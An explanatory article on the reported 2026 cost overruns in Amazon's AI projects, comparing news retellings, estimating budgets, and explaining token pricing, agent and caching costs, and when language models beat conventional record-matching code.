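# The reported cost overruns in Amazon's AI projects in 2026

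## What was reported about Amazon's AI bills

In late July 2026, senior engineers at Amazon told colleagues about three AI projects that had cost far more than planned. On the largest, Amazon spent $1.8 million using Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet to match details about authors with product listings. The project went 860% over budget, nobody noticed the spending for five months, and the system failed. The Financial Times first reported the story on 30 July. *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, from the payments and commerce news site PYMNTS, is one of the closest retellings. Technology sites in several languages covered the story over the next week, and some of them added details that are not in the closer accounts.

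These are small sums for a company of Amazon's size, but the engineers' explanation of them is notable. They said that mistakes that cost almost nothing in ordinary software had become very expensive once a language model did the work. This is largely due to how companies pay for language models, so a few terms need defining first.

### Tokens, model calls and agents

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word and sometimes part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a rule of thumb for Claude of about 3.5 English characters per token, though this varies by language. *Tokens*, an Anthropic lesson for Claude's users, splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens, because the uncommon word "tokenizer" breaks in two and the full stop counts separately. Rare strings break into more pieces than common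 words, so a web address uses more tokens than an English sentence of the same length. This probably has some bearing on the Amazon case, because a product catalogue is full of unusual names and codes, which tend to cost more per character to process than ordinary prose.

Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-priced line of language models. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm) offers it alongside Anthropic's Opus and Haiku lines. AWS also runs Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use language models without managing any machines themselves. According to AWS's *Overview* of Bedrock, it offers more than 100 models from Amazon and from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon sells Anthropic's models, uses them for its own work and owns part of the company. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of income from outside its operations,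 most of it from its investments in Anthropic. The fuller accounts of the failed job do not report whether it ran through Bedrock or which version of Sonnet the team used.

A model call is one request to a language model and the model's answer. The sample call in the Bedrock documentation takes a few lines of code, which specify a model, a limit of 1,024 tokens on the answer, and a single question. The code limits the length of that one answer but not how often a program may repeat the call, and a program that processes a catalogue has to repeat it for every item or batch of items. The customer pays for both the answer and the context, which is all the text sent to the model in one call.

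An AI agent is a program in which the model picks the next step. The program calls the model, acts on the answer (by searching a database or running code, for example), sends the result back to the model and repeats this until it stops. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* describe much the same cycle. Whoever starts an agent does not know beforehand how many calls it will make, as they would with a fixed program that makes one call per product and works as intended. There is little evidence that agents were central to the Amazon story, although several retellings present them that way.

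### From the staff meeting to TechRadar

The engineers spoke at a staff meeting on Tuesday 28 July 2026. That date comes from some of the less substantial retellings, including *Amazon burned $1.8M on a Claude project that ran 860% over budget* (2026), on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, and *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude* (2026), on the French developers' site Developpez.com. PYMNTS reported only that the meeting took place "earlier this week", which is consistent with that date. The Financial Times published its story on Thursday 30 July, the day Amazon released its second-quarter results.

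Two technology sites published their own versions the same day, Tom's Hardware as *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* and The Next Web as *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. TechSpot followed on 31 July. On 4 August, Udinmwen (2026) retold the story for TechRadar in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. The article's browser title refers to an "AI coding project that went horribly wrong", and its Apple News title refers to "menial coding tasks", nearly the same phrase Tom's Hardware had used five days earlier.

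The retellings disagree about what the Financial Times based its report on. According to PYMNTS, several people familiar with the matter described a presentation to the newspaper. TechSpot writes that the newspaper had reviewed internal discussions, and Tom's Hardware refers to "several internal reports". By 31 July a forum post by lokamoka820, *Leaked Amazon Documents Detail $1.8 Million Overrun*, was describing documents "released this week", but the fuller accounts mention no such release. The PYMNTS version is the most modest and the most specific, and the French site agrees with it on the sources, so it seems safest to treat the figures as ones that unnamed Amazon employees passed on from a presentation. Several people spoke, and two of the three amounts are given to the nearest thousand dollars, which suggests that somebody was reading from slides or notes. This is reasonable evidence,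 but much weaker than a published review that shows its calculations.

### The three projects

In the largest project, Amazon used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with the listings for their products. Presumably this was difficult for the usual reasons, such as one file giving a full name and another only initials, or two people sharing a surname, but none of the accounts explains the difficulty. They agree on the amount, the 860%, the five months and the failure.

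The reports agree less on how the project failed. PYMNTS and The Next Web write that the deployment failed, which might mean that the system went into use and did not work. Shopifreaks writes that the product never shipped, and the French site's headline also says the work was never delivered. If the system never went live, the whole $1.8 million may have gone to development and trial runs, but if it went live and then broke, some of the money may have paid for matches that Amazon could use for a while.

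The accounts also differ on what the five months measure. PYMNTS writes that the spending took five months to detect, and Tom's Hardware that detection came some five months after the problem began. Under either wording, the project could have spent most of the money in a few weeks and gone unexamined for the rest of that time. Shopifreaks writes that the project ran over budget "for five months", which is a stronger claim than the fuller accounts support.

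The second project, a financial auditing tool or set of tools, had about $541,000 in unexpected costs. Tom's Hardware noted the irony of an auditing project overspending. The third project, a system to speed up deliveries in Amazon's logistics network, cost an extra $134,000. TechSpot adds that Amazon took more than two weeks to catch the problem. PYMNTS does not mention this project. No report gives the original budget, the model used, or the outcome for either of these smaller projects, so it is unclear how serious the $541,000 overrun was. PYMNTS also reports that the engineers told staff the overspending was not a one-time event.

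The first project's $1.8 million, spread evenly over five months, is about $12,000 a day. The third project's extra $134,000, spread over a little more than two weeks, is somewhat under $10,000 a day. Nobody has reported that the money was spent evenly, but if it was, the two projects had nearly the same daily cost, and the first bill was larger mostly because more time passed before anyone checked.

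### "Trivially cheap" and "catastrophically expensive"

According to TechSpot, the engineers told the meeting that errors of this kind were "catastrophically expensive", a phrase several accounts quote, whereas similar mistakes in conventional systems had been "trivially cheap". A hypothetical example shows what they probably meant. Suppose a programmer wants to test a matching program on a thousand listings but runs it on the whole catalogue by mistake. If the program compares names by fixed rules, the mistake wastes some computer time. If it calls a model for each listing, the company pays for a call for every item in the catalogue.

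The retellings give different reasons for the change. PYMNTS reports that the engineers blamed efforts to switch tasks from conventional programming to AI models. Tom's Hardware repeats the contrast and adds that token spending rose sharply with the arrival of agents. Shopifreaks reports that the errors became expensive "after AI agents began doing the coding". Udinmwen connects the contrast with a change in pricing from subscriptions to charges by the token, and also mentions autonomous coding agents.

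Two different uses of a language model have been confused here. A team can have a model write a program, which uses tokens only for the writing, and the finished program then runs at ordinary computing prices however many records it handles. Or a team can use the model in place of a program, which uses tokens for every record. The phrase "menial coding task" describes the first use, but matching authors with listings is data processing, and the PYMNTS wording, about moving tasks from programming to models, describes the second. Coding tools may also have helped build the system, since Amazon's engineers use them as other engineers do, but none of the fuller accounts reports that they caused this bill.

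The reports also don't establish that an autonomous agent ran the matching job. PYMNTS does not mention agents, and TechSpot, Tom's Hardware and The Next Web mention them only in general remarks about why AI bills rise. An ordinary program that loops through a catalogue and makes one call per item could have produced the same total. Readers and headline writers could easily have confused this story with another one that TechSpot and Tom's Hardware mention, and the idea that agents were involved may have come from there. Earlier in 2026, AWS had outages that involved AI coding tools, and the company then restricted what those tools could do.

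### Amazon's reply

Amazon's response is worded the same wherever it appears. The company said that, as with any new technology, it was "experimenting, learning and improving how we use it", including to control costs. It objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" of teams learning from one another and "portraying them as business as usual".

Accounts differ on who said this and to whom. PYMNTS attributes it to an Amazon spokesperson's statement to PYMNTS. Tom's Hardware, citing the FT, attributes it to an internal presentation, as does TechSpot. Udinmwen calls it an "internal statement". The Next Web says only that Amazon said it.

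The content of the statement suggests that it came from the spokesperson. It complains of cherry-picking and objects to anyone portraying costly errors as normal. That makes sense as an answer to a journalist, but little sense in a presentation about those errors, for which Amazon's own senior engineers would have chosen the three examples. An early retelling probably combined the presentation that contained the figures with Amazon's statement to the press, and later writers copied the mistake, though this is a guess. The attribution matters because a line that a press office wrote for publication is weaker evidence of what Amazon's managers think than something they told their own staff.

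TechRadar's article goes further, with Udinmwen writing that Amazon "has confirmed" the case. Amazon's reply, as quoted, contains no figures or project names and does not mention Anthropic. By calling the examples small and isolated, Amazon accepted in general terms that there were some, but it confirmed none of the numbers. The headline refers to executives, but no named Amazon executive explains the costs in the text. In the fuller accounts, senior engineers explain them to colleagues. The nearest thing to a candid outside comment comes from an unnamed senior employee, whom PYMNTS quotes from the Financial Times: "It's difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs".

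### Working out the budget

None of the accounts gives the original budget for the matching project. It can be calculated from the $1.8 million and the 860%, but the result depends on whether the $1.8 million was the overrun or the total spending. If a project goes 860% over budget, the overrun is 8.6 times the budget and the total is 9.6 times the budget.

PYMNTS and TechSpot write that Amazon spent $1.8 million, which reads as the total. If so, dividing by 9.6 gives a budget of $187,500. Tom's Hardware describes cost overruns reaching $1.8 million in its opening paragraph, but a "$1.8-million bill" in the next. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Amazon je za preprosto opravilo z umetno inteligenco zapravil 1,8 milijona preveč!* (2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million more than it had planned. On that reading, dividing by 8.6 gives a budget of about $209,000.

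| | If $1.8 million was the total | If $1.8 million was the overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the matching project | $187,500 | about $209,000 |
| Overrun on the matching project | about $1.61 million | $1.8 million |
| Total spent on the matching project | $1.8 million | about $2.01 million |
| Overruns on all three projects | about $2.29 million | about $2.48 million |

The total is the better reading, since the closest account words it that way. Under either reading, somebody at Amazon expected the job to cost around $200,000. That is a considerable budget for matching records, and it suggests planned work on a large number of listings rather than a short experiment by one engineer. The $187,500 figure is approximate. If the Financial Times rounded to the nearest hundred thousand dollars, the budget could be anywhere between about $182,000 and $193,000. At a constant $12,000 a day,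 a budget of that size would have run out in a little over two weeks.

Several retellings add the three amounts of $1.8 million, $541,000 and $134,000, which come to $2,475,000. Shopifreaks gives the sum as "about $2.5 million in all", and lokamoka820 calls it the total unplanned spending on AI. But the two smaller figures are overruns, so if the $1.8 million is a total, the sum is neither what Amazon spent on the three projects nor what it spent beyond its plans. The unplanned spending would then be about $2.29 million. Amazon's total spending on the three projects is unknown because nobody has given the budgets of the smaller two.

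News outlets often compare these sums with Amazon's revenue. Tom's Hardware cites quarterly revenue of more than $181 billion and notes that the excess is less than 0.1% of Amazon's monthly revenue, a point The Next Web repeats. This is true but considerably understates the gap. At $181 billion a quarter, Amazon takes in about $60 billion a month, 0.1% of which is $60 million. The full $2.5 million is about 0.004% of a month's revenue, or less than two minutes' worth. The revenue figure is from the first quarter of 2026, when Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $181.5 billion. Amazon reported second-quarter sales of $200.6 billion on the day the Financial Times published, so the first-quarter figure was already becoming outdated when outlets quoted it, but the share is still roughly 0.004% with the newer figure.

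Comparing the overruns with Amazon's revenue shows that they clearly did not hurt the company, but it doesn't measure how well Amazon controls its teams' spending on language models. The ratio of 9.6 is a better measure of that.

### What nobody published

No published account explains what went wrong or how the matching system worked. The reports also leave out how many listings and author records it covered, how many calls it made to the model, how much text each call sent, and what price the team paid for its tokens. Because Amazon was both the seller and the customer, the $1.8 million could be a list price, a discounted price or an internal charge between departments.

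Those gaps limit what anyone can learn from the case. A language model bill is the number of calls times the tokens per call times the price per token. A total of 9.6 times the budget could come from making 9.6 times as many calls as planned, from making the planned number of calls with far more text in each, or from setting the budget too low for a program that worked as designed. The first two would be software faults, but the third would be a budgeting error that can't be blamed on a missing safeguard in the program.

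Some later retellings supply the missing details. The most confident is 凤凰网's *亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (2026), a Chinese-language article published on the news portal Phoenix on 4 August. Its title says Amazon staff burned 12.15 million yuan by letting AI write code. In this version, a single engineer used Claude Sonnet to write the matching program, which had no limit on how often it could call the model and sent requests in an endless loop. The team had no live cost alerts, and the company noticed the spending only when it reconciled its accounts. The article also reports a new rule that people must review all AI-written code in full.

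PYMNTS, TechSpot and Tom's Hardware, which all published earlier and credit the Financial Times by name, do not mention an endless loop, a lone engineer or a rule about code review. The Chinese article credits "American media" for a story that a British newspaper broke, says executives described the case, while the others say engineers did, and carries a notice that a user uploaded it and Phoenix only stores it. Its account is still plausible, since a loop without a limit could certainly produce such a bill, and TechSpot also reports that Amazon's engineers are working on automatic controls. Someone may have inferred the loop from these planned controls, which would have prevented it.

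The Next Web at first only gives examples of errors that run up a bill without causing a crash, such as a loop that keeps re-sending the same request or a job run on the whole catalogue instead of a sample. These are fair illustrations. It later states as fact that the overspend came from choosing an expensive model by default and leaving the safeguards off, but it cites neither Amazon nor the Financial Times for this. Its own figures count against the claim about the choice of model. It puts the price of Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper line, at a third of Sonnet's. If the team had sent the same text to Haiku and received answers of the same length, the bill would have been about $600,000, still more than three times a budget of $187,500.

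## How charging by the token makes small mistakes expensive

The price per token is usually higher for the text a model writes (output tokens) than for the text a customer sends (input tokens). A job that makes many similar calls therefore costs:

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts here are for a single call. A job's total cost is the cost per call multiplied by the number of calls, so a job can become very expensive even if each call costs almost nothing.

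### The price of Claude Sonnet

In early 2026, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic kept those prices when it released Sonnet 4.6 in February, and its *Pricing* page also lists them for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Amazon Bedrock sells Sonnet 4.6 at the same rates, according to CloudPrice, an independent price tracker. Bedrock adds 10% for customers who want their data to stay in a particular region.

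Sonnet 5, which came later, costs $2 and $10, a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6. But it is only about 13% cheaper for the same text, because newer Claude models split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic estimates that this produces about 30% more tokens.

For example, a call might have 2,000 input tokens (roughly 1,500 words of instructions and product data) and 200 output tokens (an answer of about 150 words). At the early 2026 prices, the input would cost $0.006 and the output $0.003, for a total of $0.009. At that rate, the matching project's estimated budget of $187,500 would pay for about 21 million calls, and $1.8 million would pay for 200 million.

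These are not estimates of what Amazon ran. Anthropic gives a 50% discount on non-urgent work processed in batches. A catalogue job could probably have used this discount, which would buy twice as many calls for the same money.

Testing this call on a hundred listings costs 90 cents, which gives a programmer little warning of what the whole catalogue will cost.

### Four ordinary faults

By comparison, a conventional program that matches records by fixed rules might handle a thousand records a second on a server that costs $0.20 an hour. At that rate, it would process a million records in about 17 minutes, for about six cents. The model in the illustration would cost $9,000 for the same records. The server's speed and price are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

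Programs routinely retry when an operation fails. In conventional code, this usually means repeating a database query, which takes a few thousandths of a second. With a language model, the expensive retries happen when the program rejects an answer the model has already produced, perhaps because a field is missing. The customer pays for both the rejected answer and its replacement. Retries can also multiply, because different layers of software often have their own retry rules. If three layers each allow three attempts, a record that always fails causes 27 calls and costs 24 cents instead of about one. If 5% of the records fail this way, the whole bill is 2.3 times what it should be.

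Another common fault is processing the same records again. Suppose a job should send only new and changed listings to the model each night, but it loses its record of which ones it has processed and sends all one million. That costs $9,000 a night, or $1.35 million over five months. The same mistake in the rule-based program would waste about $8 over the same period. There is no evidence that this happened at Amazon, but it would produce a bill of about the reported size, at a steady daily rate, without an endless loop.

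A program can also send far more context than necessary. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page of 100 kilobytes is about 25,000. Pasting the average page into every call raises the cost from $0.009 to $0.0165. Pasting the large one raises it to $0.084, more than nine times the original, even though the number of calls and the answers stay the same. When a conventional program loads more of a record than it needs, it uses some extra memory and time, but the surplus doesn't affect the matching.

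A team can also pick a more expensive model than the task requires. The same call costs 1.5 cents on Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The nearest equivalent in conventional computing is renting too large a server, which might cost a few extra dollars a day. But list prices are only a rough guide to which model is cheaper. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing models automatically, compared the actual cost of queries on eight models. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price but cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, because it split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

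Because the terms of the formula multiply, three faults that each double the bill make it eight times as large. Ordinary faults can therefore produce a total of 9.6 times the budget.

A runaway conventional program can cost a lot if a cloud service adds servers automatically, so the Amazon engineers' phrase "trivially cheap" doesn't always fit conventional software. But on a fixed set of servers, a fault that multiplies the work mostly makes the program slow. A large model provider has much more capacity than one job needs, so the extra calls go through and the customer pays for them, unless they exceed the provider's limit on how fast a customer may send requests.

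### Why agents cost more than single calls

A language model retains nothing between calls. At every step, the program running an AI agent has to send the model the original instructions, all of the model's earlier answers and the results of all the agent's earlier actions. The customer pays for that text again each time.

If an agent's instructions and tool descriptions total p tokens and each step adds k tokens to the history, the first step sends p tokens, the second p + k, and the third p + 2k. Over n steps, the agent sends np + kn(n−1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, as *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a paper on how languages differ in token use, also points out.

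With p = 5,000 and k = 2,000, ten steps send 140,000 tokens, which cost $0.42 at Sonnet's early 2026 price. Fifty steps send 2.7 million tokens, which cost $8.10, or about 19 times as much for five times as many steps. The fiftieth step alone sends 103,000 tokens and costs 31 cents. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, the output of all fifty steps adds only about 23 cents.

A stuck agent is expensive to leave running because each step costs more than the one before. After a hundred steps, the same agent would have cost $31.20 in input. By then its context would have passed 200,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6's default limit at release. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that the model could accept longer contexts in a test version, at a higher price. Anthropic has since dropped the surcharge.

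Real coding agents send even more tokens than in this example. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a June 2026 sample of activity on GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. The sample covered 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens. The average session made about 59 calls of about 125,000 tokens each, or 7.3 million tokens in total. Almost all of these tokens were probably input. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), by Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues at the software company JetBrains, found that the median call from a coding agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

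If every record in a job like Amazon's needed a ten-step agent instead of a single call, each would cost at least $0.42 instead of $0.009, and $187,500 would cover about 446,000 records instead of 21 million. A team that budgeted for single calls and then built an agent would overspend by far more than 860% if it still processed every record. None of the fuller accounts reports that Amazon's team did this.

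### What prompt caching changes

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole input and calculates a set of intermediate values for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores those values and reuses them when a later call begins with exactly the same text. The values for each token depend on everything before it, so the provider can reuse them only up to the first difference between the two texts. Caching works well for agents because the input at each step normally repeats the previous input and adds something at the end.

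On Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, storing text in the cache costs $3.75 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. Reading it back costs $0.30, a tenth of the ordinary price. The stored text expires after five minutes unless another call uses it, though customers can pay more to keep it for an hour.

In the fifty-step example, the agent would store each of 103,000 tokens once and read stored tokens about 2.6 million times. The table gives the input cost without caching, with caching, and with caching when the start of the text changes on every call.

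| | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.42 | $8.10 |
| Caching works at every step | $0.12 | $1.17 |
| Caching is on, but nothing is ever reused | $0.53 | $10.13 |

When caching works, it cuts the cost of fifty steps by about 86%. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, because the agent rereads the whole history at each step, though at a lower price.

The mistake in the last row of the table is real and easy to make. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) lists common causes, including a timestamp, a session number or a user's details near the start of the instructions. Printing the time at the top of a file doesn't affect the bill in conventional code, but a timestamp near the start of an agent's instructions can make a long run cost nearly nine times as much as it should, and the agent's answers would look the same.

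Lumer and colleagues also measured the savings from caching by running research agents on questions that required many web searches. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method, with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching reduced the cost by about 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 41% to 80% across the four models when each used its best method. These figures slightly overstate the savings because the researchers filled the cache before the measured sessions and counted that cost separately. The long fixed instructions also increased the savings, so an agent with short instructions and varied search results would probably save less.

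Caching would have helped a simple matching job less than it helps an agent. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens were identical instructions, caching them would cut the cost of each call from $0.009 to about $0.005. The rest of the cost would remain because the product data is new in every call and caching doesn't lower the output price. Providers also set a minimum length for cached text, typically between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so 1,500 tokens of instructions might not qualify.

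Sending less text does not always save money. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to a coding agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to find what was missing.

### What studies of agents found

If agents' costs vary this much with the number of steps, it matters whether anyone can predict how many steps a task will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran agents built on eight language models, including three versions of Claude Sonnet, four times on each of 500 real software bugs. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation of several exchanges about code.

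The same agent could use very different numbers of tokens on the same bug. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many as the cheapest, and in rare cases up to 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested only one model, Kimi K3, on five bugs, but repeated every setting 15 times, for 2,700 runs in total. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 25% less and 34% more than the middle value. Random variation of that size would make the most expensive of four runs cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two studies agree quite well.

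When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each bug by cost, the second-cheapest runs succeeded somewhat more often than the cheapest, but spending more than that brought no gain. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also tended to use more tokens on the 100 bugs that every model failed to fix than on the 230 that every model fixed. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep working because they cannot reliably detect when a task is beyond their abilities. A failed task can therefore easily cost more than a successful one.

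Agarwal and colleagues found a similarly weak connection in ordinary work. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. When engineers used twice their usual number of tokens in a week, they submitted only about 10% more code changes. The engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the result does not show what would happen if a company ordered them to use more. Counting code changes also misses useful work that never becomes one, such as research and planning, which many of the company's technical staff said they used agents for.

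Token use is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect a bug and estimate how many tokens it would use before starting the task. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match, and every model tended to guess too low. Two of the older Sonnet versions spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Human experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need were not much better as a guide to token use. About 7% of the bugs they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug they expected to take over an hour.

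Smékal tried to predict the cost of fixing a new bug from the costs of the other four, and was typically wrong by 161%. A single trial run on the new bug, which cost 11 cents, reduced the typical error to 36%. Even then, a team would have had to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover the cost in 90% of cases. The agents nearly always solved four of the five bugs, so costs are probably even less predictable on tasks that an agent may fail.

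Smékal also found that replacing a full specification with a short description of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one bug. These increases are considerable, but far too small to explain a bill of 9.6 times the budget.

The studies concern single tasks, whereas a catalogue job may process a million records. Random differences between records mostly cancel out at that scale, so the average cost per record should be quite stable. An 860% overrun on such a job is very unlikely to be bad luck. It would need a cause that affects a large share of the calls, or a budget that was wrong from the start. In the single-call illustration, a trial on a thousand randomly chosen listings would cost $9 and give a good estimate of the average. It would not catch a fault that appears only later, such as a nightly job that starts again from the beginning.

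### Token prices and the end of flat subscriptions

Udinmwen's article in TechRadar connected Amazon's costs with a move from subscriptions to charges by the token, and TechSpot made a similar point about the industry. That move is real, but it is separate from the price of tokens. The price of a Sonnet token stayed the same from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and then fell. For many companies, the move changed who paid when employees used a lot of tokens.

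Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost of heavy use. GitHub (2026) explained this when it announced that Copilot would start charging by token use on 1 June. Until then, a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost a user the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost. Subscription prices did not change. A business still pays $19 a month for each user, but the fee now buys $19 worth of tokens at the model makers' list prices, and the business decides whether to allow spending beyond that.

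Anthropic made a comparable change for large customers. In April, *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that monthly fees of $10 or $20 per user would cover only access to the products, with all use charged separately. Customers also had to commit to a minimum monthly spend based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Anthropic moves companies on older contracts to the new terms when they renew.

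With working caching, each session of the fifty-step agent costs about $1.17 in input, so a programmer who runs a hundred sessions a month uses about $117 worth of tokens. Under the old Copilot terms, the employer would have paid $19, provided the programmer stayed within the plan's allowance of requests. Under the new terms, it pays about $117 for the same work at the same token price, ignoring the extra credit that GitHub gave businesses for the first three months. If the programmer switched to Sonnet 5, the bill would fall only to about $101, because the extra tokens would offset part of the lower price.

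Companies' total bills combine this effect with growth in use, and published figures rarely separate the two. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports that AI spending in at least one case tripled to more than $15 million a month. It mentions both the rush to adopt AI and the new way of charging, and either could explain the increase.

The change in subscriptions probably didn't affect Amazon's matching project. Flat subscriptions are for people who use a chat or coding product. When a program sends records to a model, the company running it normally pays by the token, and this was true before 2026. The spending also began too early if it went unnoticed for five months before engineers described it on 28 July, since it would have started by late February, before either Anthropic's change or GitHub's.

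## When a language model should replace ordinary matching code

The engineers linked the unplanned spending to a move from ordinary code to AI models. The move can still make sense if the model does the task much better.

The largest case involved a form of entity matching, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, such as a person or product. Statisticians had a theory of it by 1969, and companies did it for decades without language models. Amazon's design is not public, so it is unclear how much of the work the team gave to Claude Sonnet, or whether it tried ordinary code first.

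### How ordinary code matches records

The program first puts the names and dates in the records into one format and strips the hyphens from codes such as ISBNs, so that trivial differences don't look like real ones. If two records then share a reliable identifier, the program can often match them straight away.

For the rest, it has to limit how many pairs it compares. Fifty million listings and ten million author records (both invented numbers) make 500 trillion possible pairs, which would take about 16 years to check at a million pairs a second. Blocking avoids this by grouping records that might match and comparing only within each group. Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, describe the usual rule for author names, which puts everyone with the same surname and first initial in one group.

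Mistakes in blocking are permanent. If the author file has Samuel Clemens and the listing has Mark Twain, the surname rule separates them and no later step compares them. A language model used after blocking can't fix this because it never receives the pair, as *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) points out. In *CaRL-EM*, Guo, Klein and Huang (2026) kept the ten most similar candidates for each record, and the right one was among them between 94.9% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

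The program then scores each remaining pair. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and similar records from 293 sources, combines 18 measures into one score. The measures include how many words the names share, how many letters differ, whether the names sound alike and whether the dates agree. A typical system accepts pairs above one threshold, rejects those below another and refers the rest to a person. OpenSanctions accepts many doubtful pairs, which its analysts then check, to avoid missing a sanctioned person.

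A language model usually replaces only the scoring. It can't replace the blocking, because comparing every pair would take 500 trillion calls and cost $4.5 trillion at $0.009 per call.

### Where language models do better

Fixed rules work badly on problems the programmer didn't foresee. Ordinary code needs a table to match Bill with William, and it can't compare dates if one record has none. A language model has been trained on many names and can weigh whatever fields are present.

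Authors who share a name are harder to tell apart. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name and country. Their fathers' names and national ID numbers differ, so they are clearly different people, but the OpenSanctions program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. A programmer could add a rule for conflicting ID numbers, but with a language model nobody has to write a rule for every possible conflict.

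Smith and colleagues tested that program and nine language models on samples from 755,540 labelled pairs. They report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of accepted matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches that the system finds). The program scored 91.3% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0%. The program wrongly accepted 14.1% of all pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. The F1 scores are inflated for every method because 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0%. The gap in plain accuracy is wider, with the program at 85.5% and GPT-4o at 98.4%.

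The language models made different mistakes from the program. They missed matches between names in different alphabets and rejected some true matches over small errors, such as a date that was one day off. Newer or more expensive models did not always score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.5% and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, mostly because Opus rejected more true matches.

Smith and colleagues don't give a cost per pair, but the accuracy figures show roughly what a model is worth. If each call cost $0.009, a gain of 13 percentage points would mean paying about 7 cents for each error removed, far less than the cost of an analyst's time. On easy records, where ordinary code might be wrong once in a thousand, removing each error would cost at least $9. The model is therefore worth paying for only on the hard records.

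### Using the model only for hard cases

Tuccari and colleagues tested such a mixed design on author names. They wanted to link the official register of Italian academics to author profiles in Scopus, a publication database, and picked 606 unusually difficult proposed links. In one case, two associate professors at the University of Bologna had the same name, but one worked in electronics and the other in computer science.

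The conventional method compared the works a candidate cites with those cited by other Italian academics in the same field. For the electronics professor, the overlap was 92.2% with the right profile and 5.7% with the namesake's. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead read the titles and keywords of each candidate's papers. The mixed design accepted any link with an overlap above 15% and sent the others to the model, along with the citation results.

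| Method | F1 | Time for 606 links |
|---|---|---|
| Citation overlap | 94.7% | 1.9 seconds |
| Language model alone | 93.6% | 5,381 seconds |
| Citation overlap, then the model for doubtful links | 96.7% | 1,842 seconds |

The language model alone was slightly worse than the conventional method and took about 2,800 times as long. It ran on three H100 chips, which Guo and colleagues price at $5.98 an hour each. At that rate, the model alone cost about 4.4 cents a link and the mixed design about 1.5 cents. The published precision and recall imply that the mixed design sent about 227 of the 606 links (37%) to the model. The model only reviewed links that the citation method would have rejected, so it could recover missed matches but not remove false ones. The whole gain was therefore in recall.

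The result probably overstates how well ordinary code would do in a shop. Product listings don't come with reference lists, and Tuccari and colleagues chose the 15% threshold on the same 606 links they used for the test. The mixed design also beat citation overlap by only about 15 links. The experiment is still good evidence that a team should look for an informative signal in its data that is inexpensive to compute before it sends every record to a model.

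### Small trained matchers

A team can also train a small language model for matching and run it on its own hardware. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,215 such training runs on nine datasets of products, publications, books and films. Each matcher learned from at most 8,000 labelled pairs. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), averaged an F1 of 83.0% in its best fast version. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that received no training on the task, averaged 82.0%. The best of the larger trained matchers reached 87.7%.

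The smallest matcher takes about 52 minutes on one H100 to process a million pairs, which would cost about $5.20 at Guo and colleagues' price. A million calls at $0.009 each would cost $9,000, though those calls contain much longer text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training pays for itself after a few thousand commercial calls. They recommend commercial models for small or fast-changing jobs, which wouldn't recover the cost of training and running a matcher.

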